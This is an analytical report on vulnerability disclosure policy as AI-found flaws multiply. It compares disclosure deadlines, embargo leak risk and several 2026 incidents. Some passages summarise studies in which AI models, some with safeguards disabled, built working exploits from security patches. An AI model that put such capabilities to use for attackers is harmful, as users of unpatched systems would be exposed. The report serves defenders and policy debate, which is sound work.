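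GNOME applies its deadline to all reports, whether or not the finder used AI, because finders rarely say and GNOME would otherwise have to guess. GNOME's announcement called the Linux kernel's practice of treating AI-found flaws as public "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers, who might feel they had to fix everything urgently.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took the opposite approach in June 2025 by leaving its disclosure timelines open-ended by default (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). It expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might need closer cooperation and more time to fix properly. It kept the right to publish when it judged this to be in the public interest.

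| Finder or project | Starting date | Deadline | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 13 November 2026 | 90 days, then 60 (February 2027) and 30 (January 2028) | Rare exceptions |
| Anthropic | 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | 14 days if the vendor is making progress, longer in hard cases |
| GNOME | 1 August 2026 | 30 days | None announced |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | None by default | Not needed |

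### Whether severe flaws should have shorter deadlines

Project Zero sets the same deadline for all flaws because, it claims, severity doesn't affect how soon attackers find them. Silvanovich added that a vendor who ranks flaws by severity is deciding which risks its users will bear. She thought this reasonable for minor flaws, such as a crash that nobody can exploit, but a flaw is equally available to attackers however the vendor ranks it.

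The best argument for Anthropic's approach is that vendors have limited staff. A maintainer who receives one critical flaw and ten minor ones with the same deadline may be tempted to fix the minor ones first because they are easier. An extra 15 days for the minor flaws makes it easier to start with the critical one.

The two policies differ less in practice than this dispute implies. Project Zero says it reports only flaws of substantial severity, and from January 2028 it will give vendors 30 days, the same as Anthropic gives for serious flaws. Anthropic also reports many minor flaws, including several low-severity ones in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. The remaining disagreement is mostly about flaws that Project Zero wouldn't report.

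A deadline based on severity requires somebody to rate each flaw. Anthropic records up to three ratings, from its own model, an outside security firm and the maintainer, and generally accepts the maintainer's if they disagree. A maintainer could therefore gain 15 days by rating a high-severity flaw as medium. That is a small reward for a dishonest rating, and it disappears if attackers are already using the flaw. A finder who sends only a few serious reports gains little from a second deadline, but one who sends thousands of reports of mixed quality probably needs a way to tell maintainers what to fix first.

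### Whether to set a fixed date or negotiate

For a decade, Project Zero's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date, and they often waited more than six months. This is the main evidence against negotiating disclosure dates. It is one team's account of its own experience, but it matches the complaints that led to full disclosure in the 1990s.

Willis defended fixed deadlines in 2020 as simple, consistent and fair. He wrote that everyone, including Google, should follow the same rules. Google's products account for most of the public list of overdue flaws, which gives some reason to believe him. A fixed date also helps vendors plan. Some had told Project Zero that they couldn't predict when its researchers would consider a flaw fixed, especially when dealing with more than one researcher.

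The time spent negotiating disclosure dates becomes a serious problem when there are many reports. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws by early November 2026. Spending just one hour discussing the date of each would take one person about three years of full-time work.

Supporters of negotiation can point to flaws that no deadline will make easier to fix. A change to an internet standard needs agreement among many organisations, and a new processor takes far longer than a month to design and make. Even under its strictest policies, Project Zero had to grant extensions for such cases. Negotiation also has risks. Researchers reported a serious flaw in the programming language PHP in August 2026, and attackers were trying to exploit it by late October, before the developers announced the fix (Che, in *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*).

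A fixed date with a short extension for vendors who are making progress seems a sensible compromise for most finders. Project Zero's grace period worked this way, and vendors used it to fix 238 flaws that would otherwise have become public without a patch. But somebody has to judge whether the vendor is making progress, and Project Zero decided it could no longer do this sort of work. Anthropic will face the same problem on a larger scale.

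### More reports than people to fix them

Shorter deadlines can make vendors reorganize their work but don't give them more engineers. The largest public count of AI-found flaws suggests that maintainers are struggling, although it is easy to misread. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and, as far as the company knew, patched 629, or 12 per cent of those reported.

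Much of the gap may reflect how recent the reports are. The newest ones on Anthropic's list dated from 31 October, two days before the count, and hardly anyone could have patched those. If the number of reports doubled every month and maintainers fixed every flaw exactly three months after hearing of it, only the reports more than three months old would have patches. These would make up one-eighth of the total, or 12.5 per cent, which is almost the same as Anthropic's figure, even though every flaw would eventually be fixed. The doubling is an invented assumption, so the example isn't evidence that maintainers are doing well, but it does show that we can't judge their performance from the ratio.

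The total also combines checked and unchecked reports. Outside security firms had checked 1,862 of the flaws before Anthropic sent them, and confirmed about 94 per cent of everything they reviewed. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, and warns that some may be false alarms, which maintainers will not patch. If all 629 patches were for checked reports, 34 per cent of those reports would have a patch. A better measure would take all the valid flaws reported in a given month and count how many had patches after 30, 60 and 90 days, as the table of Project Zero's reports does.

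Anthropic's figures also show a delay before the deadline starts. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, over 4,000 more than the company had passed on through that route. Some were duplicates of earlier reports, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. It also tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

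Suppose that Anthropic finds 20 flaws in a project that can fix five a month. If it reports them all at once with a 30-day deadline, 15 will become public without a patch. If it reports five a month, the maintainers will meet every deadline, but they won't hear about the last five flaws until three months after Anthropic found them. Those flaws will stay unfixed for up to four months, despite the 30-day deadline. If other people's models can find the same flaws, as Anthropic argues, they can do so during those months. Pacing the reports is still probably better than publishing 15 unfixed flaws, but it can leave users exposed for much longer than the official deadline.

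Large companies have the same difficulty. In April 2026 Microsoft used Anthropic's Mythos model on SharePoint, its collaboration software, and found 90 critical flaws and 141 important ones in a month. A manager told engineers in May that they were in "a mad dash" to catch up, according to a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished. Microsoft found these flaws itself, so no outside deadline applied to them, but its engineers have to fix them alongside the ones outsiders report.

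Many other reports are worthless. On 1 October 2026 Google's open-source bounty programme stopped accepting reports of flaws in the code of Google's own projects. Root.cz, a Czech technology site, reported that Google blamed a surge in automated reports, the vast majority of them invalid. The programme still accepted reports about attacks on the software's supply chain, and Google promised more information in early 2027. A false report takes almost no effort to write, but an engineer has to investigate it before rejecting it. Google also says the average report to its main bounty programme is three times as long as it used to be.

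Six weeks after that suspension, Project Zero announced shorter deadlines for everyone else. The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because Project Zero checks its findings carefully and Silvanovich accepts that vendors may treat poor reports differently. But maintainers have to read reports to tell the good ones from the bad. Ondřej Surý, who maintains PHP packages for two versions of Linux, told The Indian Express that his employer, the Internet Systems Consortium, had seen a sharp rise in reports in 2026, though relatively few were serious. He does much of his PHP work on top of a full-time job.

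This is the background to Marcus Hutchins's warning that maintainers will burn out. According to ITPro, Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except one that took 31. The team's public list is consistent with this, but it contains only about ten such reports. They went to the Linux kernel and two small libraries, and many kernel developers are paid. Her reply is good evidence that open-source projects can quickly fix the flaws described in a few well-written reports. But Hutchins was talking about what happens eventually, and her reply doesn't show how long volunteers will keep fixing flaws quickly when hundreds of reports arrive.

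The person who tracks vulnerability reports for GNOME is giving up the job after almost six years of recording reports, publishing them at the deadline and requesting CVE numbers, with support from Red Hat. The announcement of the 30-day deadline described the work as largely secretarial and not huge in volume, but tiring. It also said that this person would take on no new reports after 1 November 2026, and that nobody had yet volunteered to take over.

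## How much to publish before and after a patch

A finder who has set a deadline still has to decide how much to publish before and on that date. The finder of the archive flaw could announce only that she has found a flaw, release a program that uses it to take control of the server, or publish something in between.

| What the finder publishes | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
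| That a flaw exists | Very little they can act on | Almost nothing |
| Which product has it | Customers can ask about a fix and prepare to install it | A smaller area to search |
| How to reduce the risk | Customers can protect themselves before a patch exists | A hint about which feature is at fault |
| Where the flaw lies | Other developers can look for the same mistake, and security teams can watch for attacks on it | Most of the search is over |
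| A proof of concept | Customers can test their own systems and check the patch | A starting point for an exploit |
| A working exploit | Security teams can rehearse a real attack | An attack that needs little skill |

How much each step helps attackers depends on the flaw. Anyone who learns that the file server doesn't check file names can build a malicious archive in minutes, so knowing the location of that flaw is nearly as useful as having an exploit. An attacker who knows the exact line of code that causes a memory error in a web browser may still need weeks of skilled work to gain control of a machine. Withholding exploit code therefore protects the browser's users much more than the file server's.

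### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement names the vendor and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis explained that the team had been finding flaws in chips and their drivers, which other companies build into their own products. A chip maker may have a fix long before a phone maker includes it in an update. Willis called this delay the "upstream patch gap". He hoped the announcements would prompt companies further down the chain to ask for fixes and pass them on sooner.

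The results so far are hard to judge because Project Zero's list of reports rarely gives the date on which a fix first reached a user's device. As of 3 November 2026, that date was "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports on that year's list. In the other 11 cases, the fix reached users on the day the vendor released it, mostly because the vendor supplies the product directly, as Microsoft does with Windows. The list therefore doesn't measure the delay that prompted it, though phone makers may still have found the announcements useful.

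Willis expected people to object that even this much information helps attackers, but he denied it, calling the announcement "an alert, not a blueprint". On 3 November, however, the list showed 44 open reports that hadn't reached their deadlines, and 25 of them concerned Apple's image codecs, the code that decodes pictures. Attackers can see from the list where a skilled team has recently found many unfixed flaws, and can point an AI tool at the same code. This probably matters little for Apple, because attackers already know that phones decode pictures sent by strangers. It would matter more for an obscure library that few people had thought to search.

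Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure on vendors but worried that announcements with no indication of severity could cause unnecessary panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader, Ian McKellar, replied that half of the flaws listed at the time were in Google's own products.

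### Proving knowledge without revealing it

Anthropic uses a method that reveals less. For each flaw its models find, it can publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its hash or to write a second document with the same hash. Publishing a hash therefore commits the finder to a particular text before anyone else can read it.

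Anthropic describes the procedure on the page that hosts its ledger of hashes:

1. The company writes a file that records the project, the location of the flaw, the technical details, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. The file also contains a hash of the proof of concept.
2. It computes the hash of the whole file with a standard function, SHA-3-512, and publishes only that hash and the date.
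3. After reporting the flaw to the maintainers, it adds the status of the report, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
4. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of flaw and publishes the original file. Anyone can compute the file's hash and check that it matches the one in the ledger.

A match shows that Anthropic had written that exact description by the time the hash appeared. If somebody else publishes the same flaw in the meantime, the company can prove it didn't copy the finding, which is useful when several people may find a flaw within days of each other.

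The proof has weak points. Anthropic runs the ledger, so outsiders have to trust the date unless someone independent saved a copy at the time. A dishonest finder could also commit to hundreds of guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a hash, so withdrawn entries stay visible. But if the company withdraws an entry before revealing it, outsiders see only its hash and date and can't check what the file contained.

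A hash also does not hide a text that others can guess. If the finder of the archive flaw hashed the sentence "The server does not check file names", an attacker could hash thousands of likely sentences and look for a match. Anthropic's files contain too much detail for this to work. A finder with only a short note can prevent such guessing by adding a long random number to the note before hashing it.

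The ledger gives attackers almost no information because it doesn't name the product until the end. But without that name, a phone maker has no reason to ask its suppliers for a fix, so the ledger can't replace Project Zero's announcements.

### A patch reveals the flaw

When a vendor releases a patch, it reveals much of what the finder was keeping secret, because anyone can compare the old and new versions. For the file server, the comparison reveals the missing check on file names. Specialists can make the same comparison without the source code, but it takes more work.

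Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) automated part of this work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Their software took the old and new versions of a program and produced an input that triggered the flaw in the old one. It succeeded with five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes. Earlier research had found that it took about 24 hours for 80 per cent of the computers using Windows Update to check for a new patch. The first people to receive a patch could therefore attack many computers that did not yet have it.

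The result was narrower than the paper's title suggests. The method covered only flaws that a vendor fixes by adding a check, and the researchers counted an input as an exploit if it made the program behave unsafely, even if it only caused a crash. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that these were not working exploits and that the researchers had automated only one of the many steps needed to build one.

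Language models can now do more of those steps. In 2026 Himanshu Anand, who had been the eleventh person to report the online-store flaw, read an announcement of security patches for React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. The Decoder reported that he had a working exploit 30 minutes later, with an AI model doing most of the work. The exploit could only make a server stop responding, and Anand ran it against a test application on his own machine. He also had React's explanation of the fixes, so his result doesn't show what a model can do with a patch alone.

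Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at Anthropic, described in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. (An n-day is a publicly known flaw that some users haven't patched.) They gave the company's models 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. They removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written for each fix and withheld the security advisories. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, triggered 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for eight.

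The first exploit took just under an hour to develop. Mozilla had put the fix for that flaw in its public code 18 days before releasing the version of Firefox that contained it, so for most of that time an attacker could have had an exploit while users had no update to install. The median delay for the 18 patches was 19 days. When an open-source project publishes a fix before releasing the update, even users who update promptly can be exposed.

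The researchers also tested the models on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, without giving them the source code. Mythos Preview built exploits for eight of these, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those 14.

These results come from a developer testing its own models, and building an exploit is only one part of an attack. The Firefox tests used only the browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic's public models did much worse. The best of them, Opus 4.8, built two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows. Xiao and colleagues had switched off those models' safeguards, although The Hacker News' *N-day is Becoming N-Hour. Patching Faster Won't Save You* (2026) reported that the safeguards were on. Even Mythos Preview failed to build an exploit for 10 of the Firefox flaws and 13 of the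 Windows ones.

### How quickly attackers use patches

Attackers seem to be getting faster, but the figures are uncertain. Google's analysts reported that the average time from a patch to an exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, according to OpenNET's *Google проанализировал уязвимости, в 2023 году задействованные для совершения атак*. Most of that fall came before language models could write exploits, so AI can't be the whole explanation. The five-day average is also hard to reconcile with the finding that 44 per cent of the flaws first exploited after a patch went unused for more than a month. Those flaws alone would bring a simple average to at least 13 days, so the analysts may have excluded extreme cases.

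The average time between a flaw's publication and its first known use by attackers fell from nearly a year in 2021 to about a day in 2026, according to the website Zero Day Clock, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*. The average includes only flaws that attackers are known to have used. A flaw published in 2026 but first used in 2027 isn't in the data yet, so the latest year's average will always look too short.

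Most patches never lead to an observed attack. Google observed attacks on only 0.23 per cent of the flaws published between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). But Google's rounded figures imply that attackers began using about 6.6 already-public flaws a month in 2026, up from 2.6 a month in 2025. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and published code. The number of flaws published each month also doubled between January and August, which could account for part of the increase.

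### Whether to wait after the patch

Vendors complained that Project Zero's 2020 rule let the team publish technical details before most users had installed the patch. Willis (2021) responded with the "90+30" policy, which gave vendors 90 days to write a patch and users 30 days from its release to install it before details came out. A patch on day 47 meant details on day 77, and a patch on day 83 meant details on day 113. NetSec.News' *Google Project Zero Adds 30-Day Grace Period to Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reported that Willis hoped separating the two periods would also reduce the argument over whether details help attackers or defenders more. He planned to shorten both periods gradually.

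The team dropped the 30-day delay in November 2026 because attackers can now quickly use a patch to develop an exploit. According to Help Net Security, the team treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, which it calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", and argues that withholding the details may give users a false sense of safety.

The new policy sometimes gives users more time to install a patch before the flaw's details are published. With publication fixed at day 90, a vendor that releases a patch on day 47 gives its users 43 days to install it, 13 more than before, but one that releases it on day 83 gives them only seven. Under the 30-day deadline planned for 2028, a patch released on day 25 will leave users five days.

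Anthropic waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. It cut the wait from 45 days when it shortened its disclosure deadlines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic says the wait gives users time to install the fix before detailed instructions for exploiting the flaw are public. It may publish sooner if the details are already out or would help defenders stop attacks in progress, and later if the patch is unusually hard to install or affects unusually many users.

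Google's own policies on publishing flaws are inconsistent. Google says its main bug bounty programme will automatically publish reports that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix, starting with reports submitted in December 2026.

Project Zero and Anthropic agree that attackers can learn a great deal from a patch, but disagree about how much is left to protect. Experiments by Anthropic's own researchers can be used to support either position. A model that needs an hour to build an exploit makes a 30-day wait look pointless. But the strongest model failed on more than half of the patches, and the public models failed on nearly all of them, which is the best argument for waiting. For those flaws, a finder who published a working exploit would have given attackers something they couldn't easily get from the patch.

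Attackers also have to choose which patches to study. Vendors and researchers published 10,740 flaws in August 2026. A detailed report with a demonstration helps even attackers who could have built the exploit themselves, because it shows them that the flaw is worth the effort.

The value of the wait also depends on how quickly users update. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates automatically, typically offers a patch to 90 per cent of a company's enrolled devices within seven days. According to The Hacker News, the median time to fix a flaw that attackers were known to be using was 43 days in figures from the telecoms company Verizon, and only 26 per cent of such flaws were ever fully fixed. A 30-day wait helps users who update in the first month, but not a hospital that takes three months.

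A sensible compromise is to explain the flaw when the patch comes out and hold back the exploit code for a few weeks. The explanation adds little to what the patch reveals, and it helps administrators decide how urgently to install it. The delay matters most for flaws that are hard to exploit and achieves almost nothing for a flaw like the one in the file server, where the explanation is enough to build an attack.

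### Whether published exploits cause attacks

This compromise assumes that exploit code helps attackers more than defenders, at least in the first weeks. The evidence for that is suggestive at best. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* linked full disclosure to faster attacks but didn't isolate the effect of exploit code.

Two cases in Google's 2023 data show how much the effect of a public exploit can vary. Someone published a working exploit for a flaw in WooCommerce Payments, an add-on for online stores, eight days after the technical details appeared, and attacks began two days later. Fortinet's FortiOS, which runs on firewalls, had a public exploit after only three days, but attacks took about three months to start. The WooCommerce attack needed a single web request, whereas the FortiOS attack had to defeat a protection that places data at unpredictable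 addresses in memory. OpenNET's account fits the idea that published code matters most when unskilled people can use it. Two cases can't establish this, and the FortiOS attackers may have gone unnoticed for a while.

React2Shell, a flaw in React, shows that publication can bring benefits as well as harm. React's developers released a patch on 3 December 2025, and a public exploit appeared within 30 hours, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. When the security company Darktrace later connected a decoy server to the internet, attackers reached it within two minutes. It's unclear from the decoy whether they used the public exploit or wrote their own from the patch. Meanwhile, honest researchers trying to get around the patch found two more flaws in the same part of React. React (2025) released further patches and told users to update again.

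Comparing flaws with and without public exploits would not show whether publication increases attacks either, because people tend to write exploits for serious flaws in popular products, which attackers would probably target anyway. A fair comparison would need pairs of similar flaws where an exploit became public for only one of them, ideally by chance. The benefit to defenders is even harder to measure. A published exploit can expose a faulty patch, but nobody can count the attacks this prevents.

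## Flaws that many organisations must fix together

A finder who reports a flaw to one vendor has to trust only that vendor to keep quiet. The archive flaw is harder to contain because it came from a shared library. If 40 companies ship that library, the first to release a patch exposes the customers of the other 39. Flaws in protocols, the rules programs follow to communicate, cause the same problem. So do flaws in processors, which makers of operating systems may have to work around because nobody can replace all the chips. The finder then needs an embargo, which means trusting dozens of organisations, many of them competitors, to keep the flaw secret.

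### The chance of a leak

Suppose that each of *n* parties leaks the secret with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of them keep quiet with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each party independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent with ten parties and about 39 per cent with fifty. With 69 parties, a leak is slightly more likely than not. The 1 per cent is an illustration, since nobody has measured how often embargo members leak.

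The risk of a leak depends as much on how long a flaw is kept secret as on how many organisations know about it. If each organisation has a 0.05 per cent chance of leaking on any given day, ten that keep a secret for 20 days run the same risk as fifty that keep it for four, about 10 per cent. This is a reason to tell organisations in stages. Suppose that five need 60 days to write and test a fix, and 45 others need only five days to prepare it for their customers. Telling all fifty at the start gives a 78 per cent chance of a leak. Telling the 45 only five days before the release reduces it to 23 per cent.

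The formula treats every organisation as equally careful and assumes that the finder knows who has the secret. In practice, one member may tell a friend, who tells someone else.

### Three older embargoes

| Flaw | Who heard early | How long the secret lasted | How secrecy ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS, 2008 | Makers of DNS software and a few experts | 99 days from their first meeting to the patches, then 13 more for the details | An outsider guessed the method and a company that knew it confirmed the guess by mistake |
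| Heartbleed, 2014 | OpenSSL's developers and a few internet companies | 6 days | A second finder reported it, so OpenSSL published two days early |
| Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–18 | Chip makers and large software and cloud companies | 216 days | Outsiders drew conclusions from public changes to Linux, and the companies published six days early |

Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, discovered that attackers could plant false entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, and so send a bank's customers to a fake site. Sixteen people met at Microsoft in March 2008 and agreed to release patches together on 8 July. The patch made forgery harder in general, so it didn't directly reveal Kaminsky's method. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public until his conference talk in August, but one of them published a good guess on 21 July, and working exploits followed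 within days.

OpenSSL's embargo was much shorter and included few companies. Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for other people's websites, repaired its servers before the announcement. Yahoo had no warning, and its mail service was still exposing passwords the day after. Spectre and Meltdown required far more preparation, and smaller cloud companies that had not been told in advance had to work out a response after the news broke.

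In all three cases, people outside the embargo ended the secrecy by guessing, finding the flaw themselves or reading public code. The formula counts only people who were told about the flaw, so it probably understates the risk for a flaw that others can find.

### Why Linux has two clocks

Linux kernel developers write the kernel's fixes, but most users get them from a distribution such as Debian or Ubuntu, which packages the kernel with other software. Each group has a private mailing list for security problems, and their embargo periods start at different points.

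According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel security team prefers to release a fix as soon as a robust one exists. The reporter or an affected party can ask for a delay of up to seven days from then, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only to allow for testing and large rollouts. On the linux-distros list, where distributions prepare their updates, the period of secrecy starts with the first message, whether or not a fix exists, and has traditionally lasted at most 14 days.

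These rules suit the two groups' different jobs. The kernel team wants bugs fixed and gains little from withholding a finished fix. The distributions' list shares a secret with many competing organisations, so it makes sense to limit how long they keep it. But if a reporter writes to both on the same day and the fix takes 20 days, the distributions' 14-day limit expires six days before there is a fix to install.

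The documentation therefore advises reporters not to contact linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a fix. It also says the kernel team leaves coordination between distributions to others. As a result, the distributions may get no advance notice unless the reporter contacts linux-distros once the fix is accepted.

### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

In late April 2026 a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw it had found with an hour-long AI scan. The Decoder reported that a 732-byte script gave an attacker complete control of nearly every Linux distribution released since 2017. The attacker first needed some access to the machine, such as an ordinary user account. The kernel developers had known about the flaw, but the distributions were unprepared when the exploit appeared.

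Greg Kroah-Hartman answered complaints about this on 4 May in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026), a discussion on the oss-security mailing list. He wrote that the flaw had not looked special until the submitter published exploit code "to show off their tool". Asked whether the original report had included an exploit or explained how serious the flaw was, he couldn't remember, because it had arrived "months and hundreds, if not thousands, of reports ago". That timing is hard to reconcile with Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026), which dates the discovery to April. Whichever date is right, a team that handles so many reports is poorly placed to notice which one the distributions urgently need to hear about.

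Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, did contact the distributions about Dirty Frag, a pair of kernel flaws he had found in late April that together had much the same effect as Copy Fail. He sent the details to linux-distros and agreed to a five-day embargo ending on 12 May. An unnamed third party published an exploit the day the embargo began, according to It's FOSS's *Dirty Frag is a New Linux Exploit That Grants Root*.

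Kim then released his account, with exploit code and a script that removed the vulnerable parts of the kernel. *Dirty Frag*, a report on the Linux news site LWN, quotes him as saying that the list's maintainers had asked him to publish and that no patches or CVE numbers existed yet. Since an exploit was already public, withholding all of this would mainly have kept the script from administrators who could use it, though it is harder to see why they needed a second exploit.

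Accounts differ on how the embargo failed. *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability* (Tok, 2026) repeated Kim's statement that an unrelated third party had broken it. The Decoder wrote that third parties had discovered the same class of flaw independently. If The Decoder is right, the embargo would have failed even if everyone on the list had kept the secret. Its account is plausible because thousands of people had just learned from Copy Fail what kind of mistake to look for.

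There is less evidence of attacks than the headlines suggested. The Decoder reported that Iranian attackers used Copy Fail within days to hijack servers, and that Microsoft's Defender security team confirmed attacks using Dirty Frag within 24 hours. Both claims are second-hand, and even if they are correct, they don't show whether the attackers relied on the published exploits.

### How the PHP embargo collapsed

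The largest embargo of 2026 concerned PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The PHP Foundation, which pays developers to maintain the language, had known of an underlying weakness since 2024 but saw no way to exploit or fix it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reported that the security company Calif began an audit at the Foundation's request on 30 July. On 11 August one of its researchers found an exploitable flaw with help from OpenAI's tools. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, made an independent discovery. The repair took about two months because it required major changes to PHP's engine.

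Distributions and companies that support old versions of PHP received the patches in advance. The plan was to release everything on 22 October at 14:00 UTC, but the secret came apart over two days. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) relays the Foundation's timeline, also in UTC:

- **20 October, about 15:00:** The CVE numbers of two flaws began to spread on forums and social media, without technical details.
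- **19:30:** PHP's developers announced the coming patches and moved the release forward by a day.
- **About 20:00:** Calif posted a video of its proof of concept by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies circulated.
- **21 October, 07:41:** Chainguard, a software security company that had received the patches early, published software containing them, more than six hours before the new release time.

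A self-employed consultant using the name petecooper was one of the first people to post the CVE numbers. In an apology reported by Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, petecooper said that a contact had denied there was any embargo, and that the contact's own source had said the same. If so, the instruction to keep quiet got lost as the news passed from person to person. Two months earlier, the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) had warned about a related weakness in the reporting tool that many open-source projects use. The tool's advisories have no field for an embargo date, so the maintainer and the reporter have to agree on one themselves.

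Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, apologized for the early release but defended it. He told POLITICO that attackers were already using the flaw, a claim others disputed, and conceded that the amount of evidence needed to break an embargo was a "grey area", according to Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*.

Amazon later published data that partly support him. Its decoy servers had recorded one attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October and several more from about 02:00 on 21 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Amazon didn't know how the first attacker had learned of the flaws, or whether the later attempts would have worked on real systems.

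But a few early attackers don't prove that Chainguard was right to release its patch. The release gave everyone else a patched program to compare with the old one, while most users had no patch to install. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* noted that PHP's developers had reserved the right to publish early if the details became public or attacks began. Lorenc could have taken his evidence to them, and they could have released the patch to everyone at once.

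The early release probably did less damage than people might assume from the argument about it. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the official announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the flaws were hard to exploit on live systems. The disruption was more visible, since London's Metropolitan Police and several Dutch government services took websites offline as a precaution.

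Slow patching left users exposed for far longer than Chainguard did. In mid-November, more than half of the affected servers still lacked the patch, according to figures from the internet-scanning company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). The true share is uncertain because many servers don't show their version number and some patched versions keep the old number.

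### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI, which had coordinated much of the PHP response, turned the experience into a proposal for critical flaws in widely used software. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use AI models to search for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
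2. Organisations that need a head start begin to prepare. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, while a security company writes rules to block attacks.
3. Governments join the response.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help people install the patch.

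Widening the group later, in stage four, follows the same logic as the example of the fifty organisations, since most members hold the secret only briefly. OpenAI would choose early recipients by their role in protecting others, the time they need to act and their ability to handle sensitive information, but the maintainers would make the final decision. Each recipient would get only what its work requires, which could range from signs of attack to a working exploit. The group would reconsider the date if the flaw leaked, attackers began using it, a public patch revealed it or slow repairs put users at greater risk.

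Following these stages might have led to a better decision on the morning of 21 October, because under them a leak is a reason for the group to change the plan together. They might not have stopped petecooper, who was never in the group. OpenAI also asked others how long embargoes should last and how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks, the two numbers that matter most in the formula.

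The security companies in stage two can also reveal the flaw by blocking attacks too early. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* argues that a company shouldn't switch on a new blocking rule before the agreed date, because attackers can send test requests and infer the flaw from what the rule rejects. Fastly is criticizing a competitor, but the argument is sound whenever outsiders can probe the filter. Waiting, however, leaves customers whom the rule could have protected exposed until the embargo ends.

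### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to search for flaws before the model is generally available. The partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan. The aim is to let defenders repair their systems before attackers have similar tools.

Project Glasswing partners at first had to keep their findings within the programme, so a partner that learned of a flaw in shared software wasn't allowed to warn other companies at risk. Anthropic later let partners share findings with other companies' security teams, open-source maintainers, regulators, the press and the public, subject to the usual norms of disclosure. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported the change, along with a criticism that the change doesn't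 resolve. The 40 to 50 organisations in the programme still see the results first, and everyone else depends on what they choose to share.

Wider sharing also makes leaks more likely. Telling the maintainer who has to write the fix is probably worth that risk. It is harder to justify telling another large company that can do nothing until the fix exists.

### Who should hear first

Telling large firms first can protect more websites for the same risk of a leak. Suppose that ten hosting companies run 60 per cent of the affected websites and the next 40 run 15 per cent. If each company has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, telling the top ten creates a leak risk of about 10 per cent and lets the hosts of most affected sites prepare. Telling the other 40 adds about 30 percentage points of risk to cover another 15 per cent of sites. For each point of risk, telling the top ten covers about twelve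 times as many sites as telling the next 40.

The remaining 25 per cent of sites bear the risk of a leak and get nothing in return. A dentist's practice may benefit without knowing it if one of the ten companies hosts its website, but not if it runs its own server. Early access is also a commercial advantage, because customers have reason to move to a provider that learns of flaws first. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* complained that companies had treated privileged knowledge of the PHP flaws as a marketing asset and raced to publish. Akamai sells similar protection, so it has an interest in how its rivals behave.

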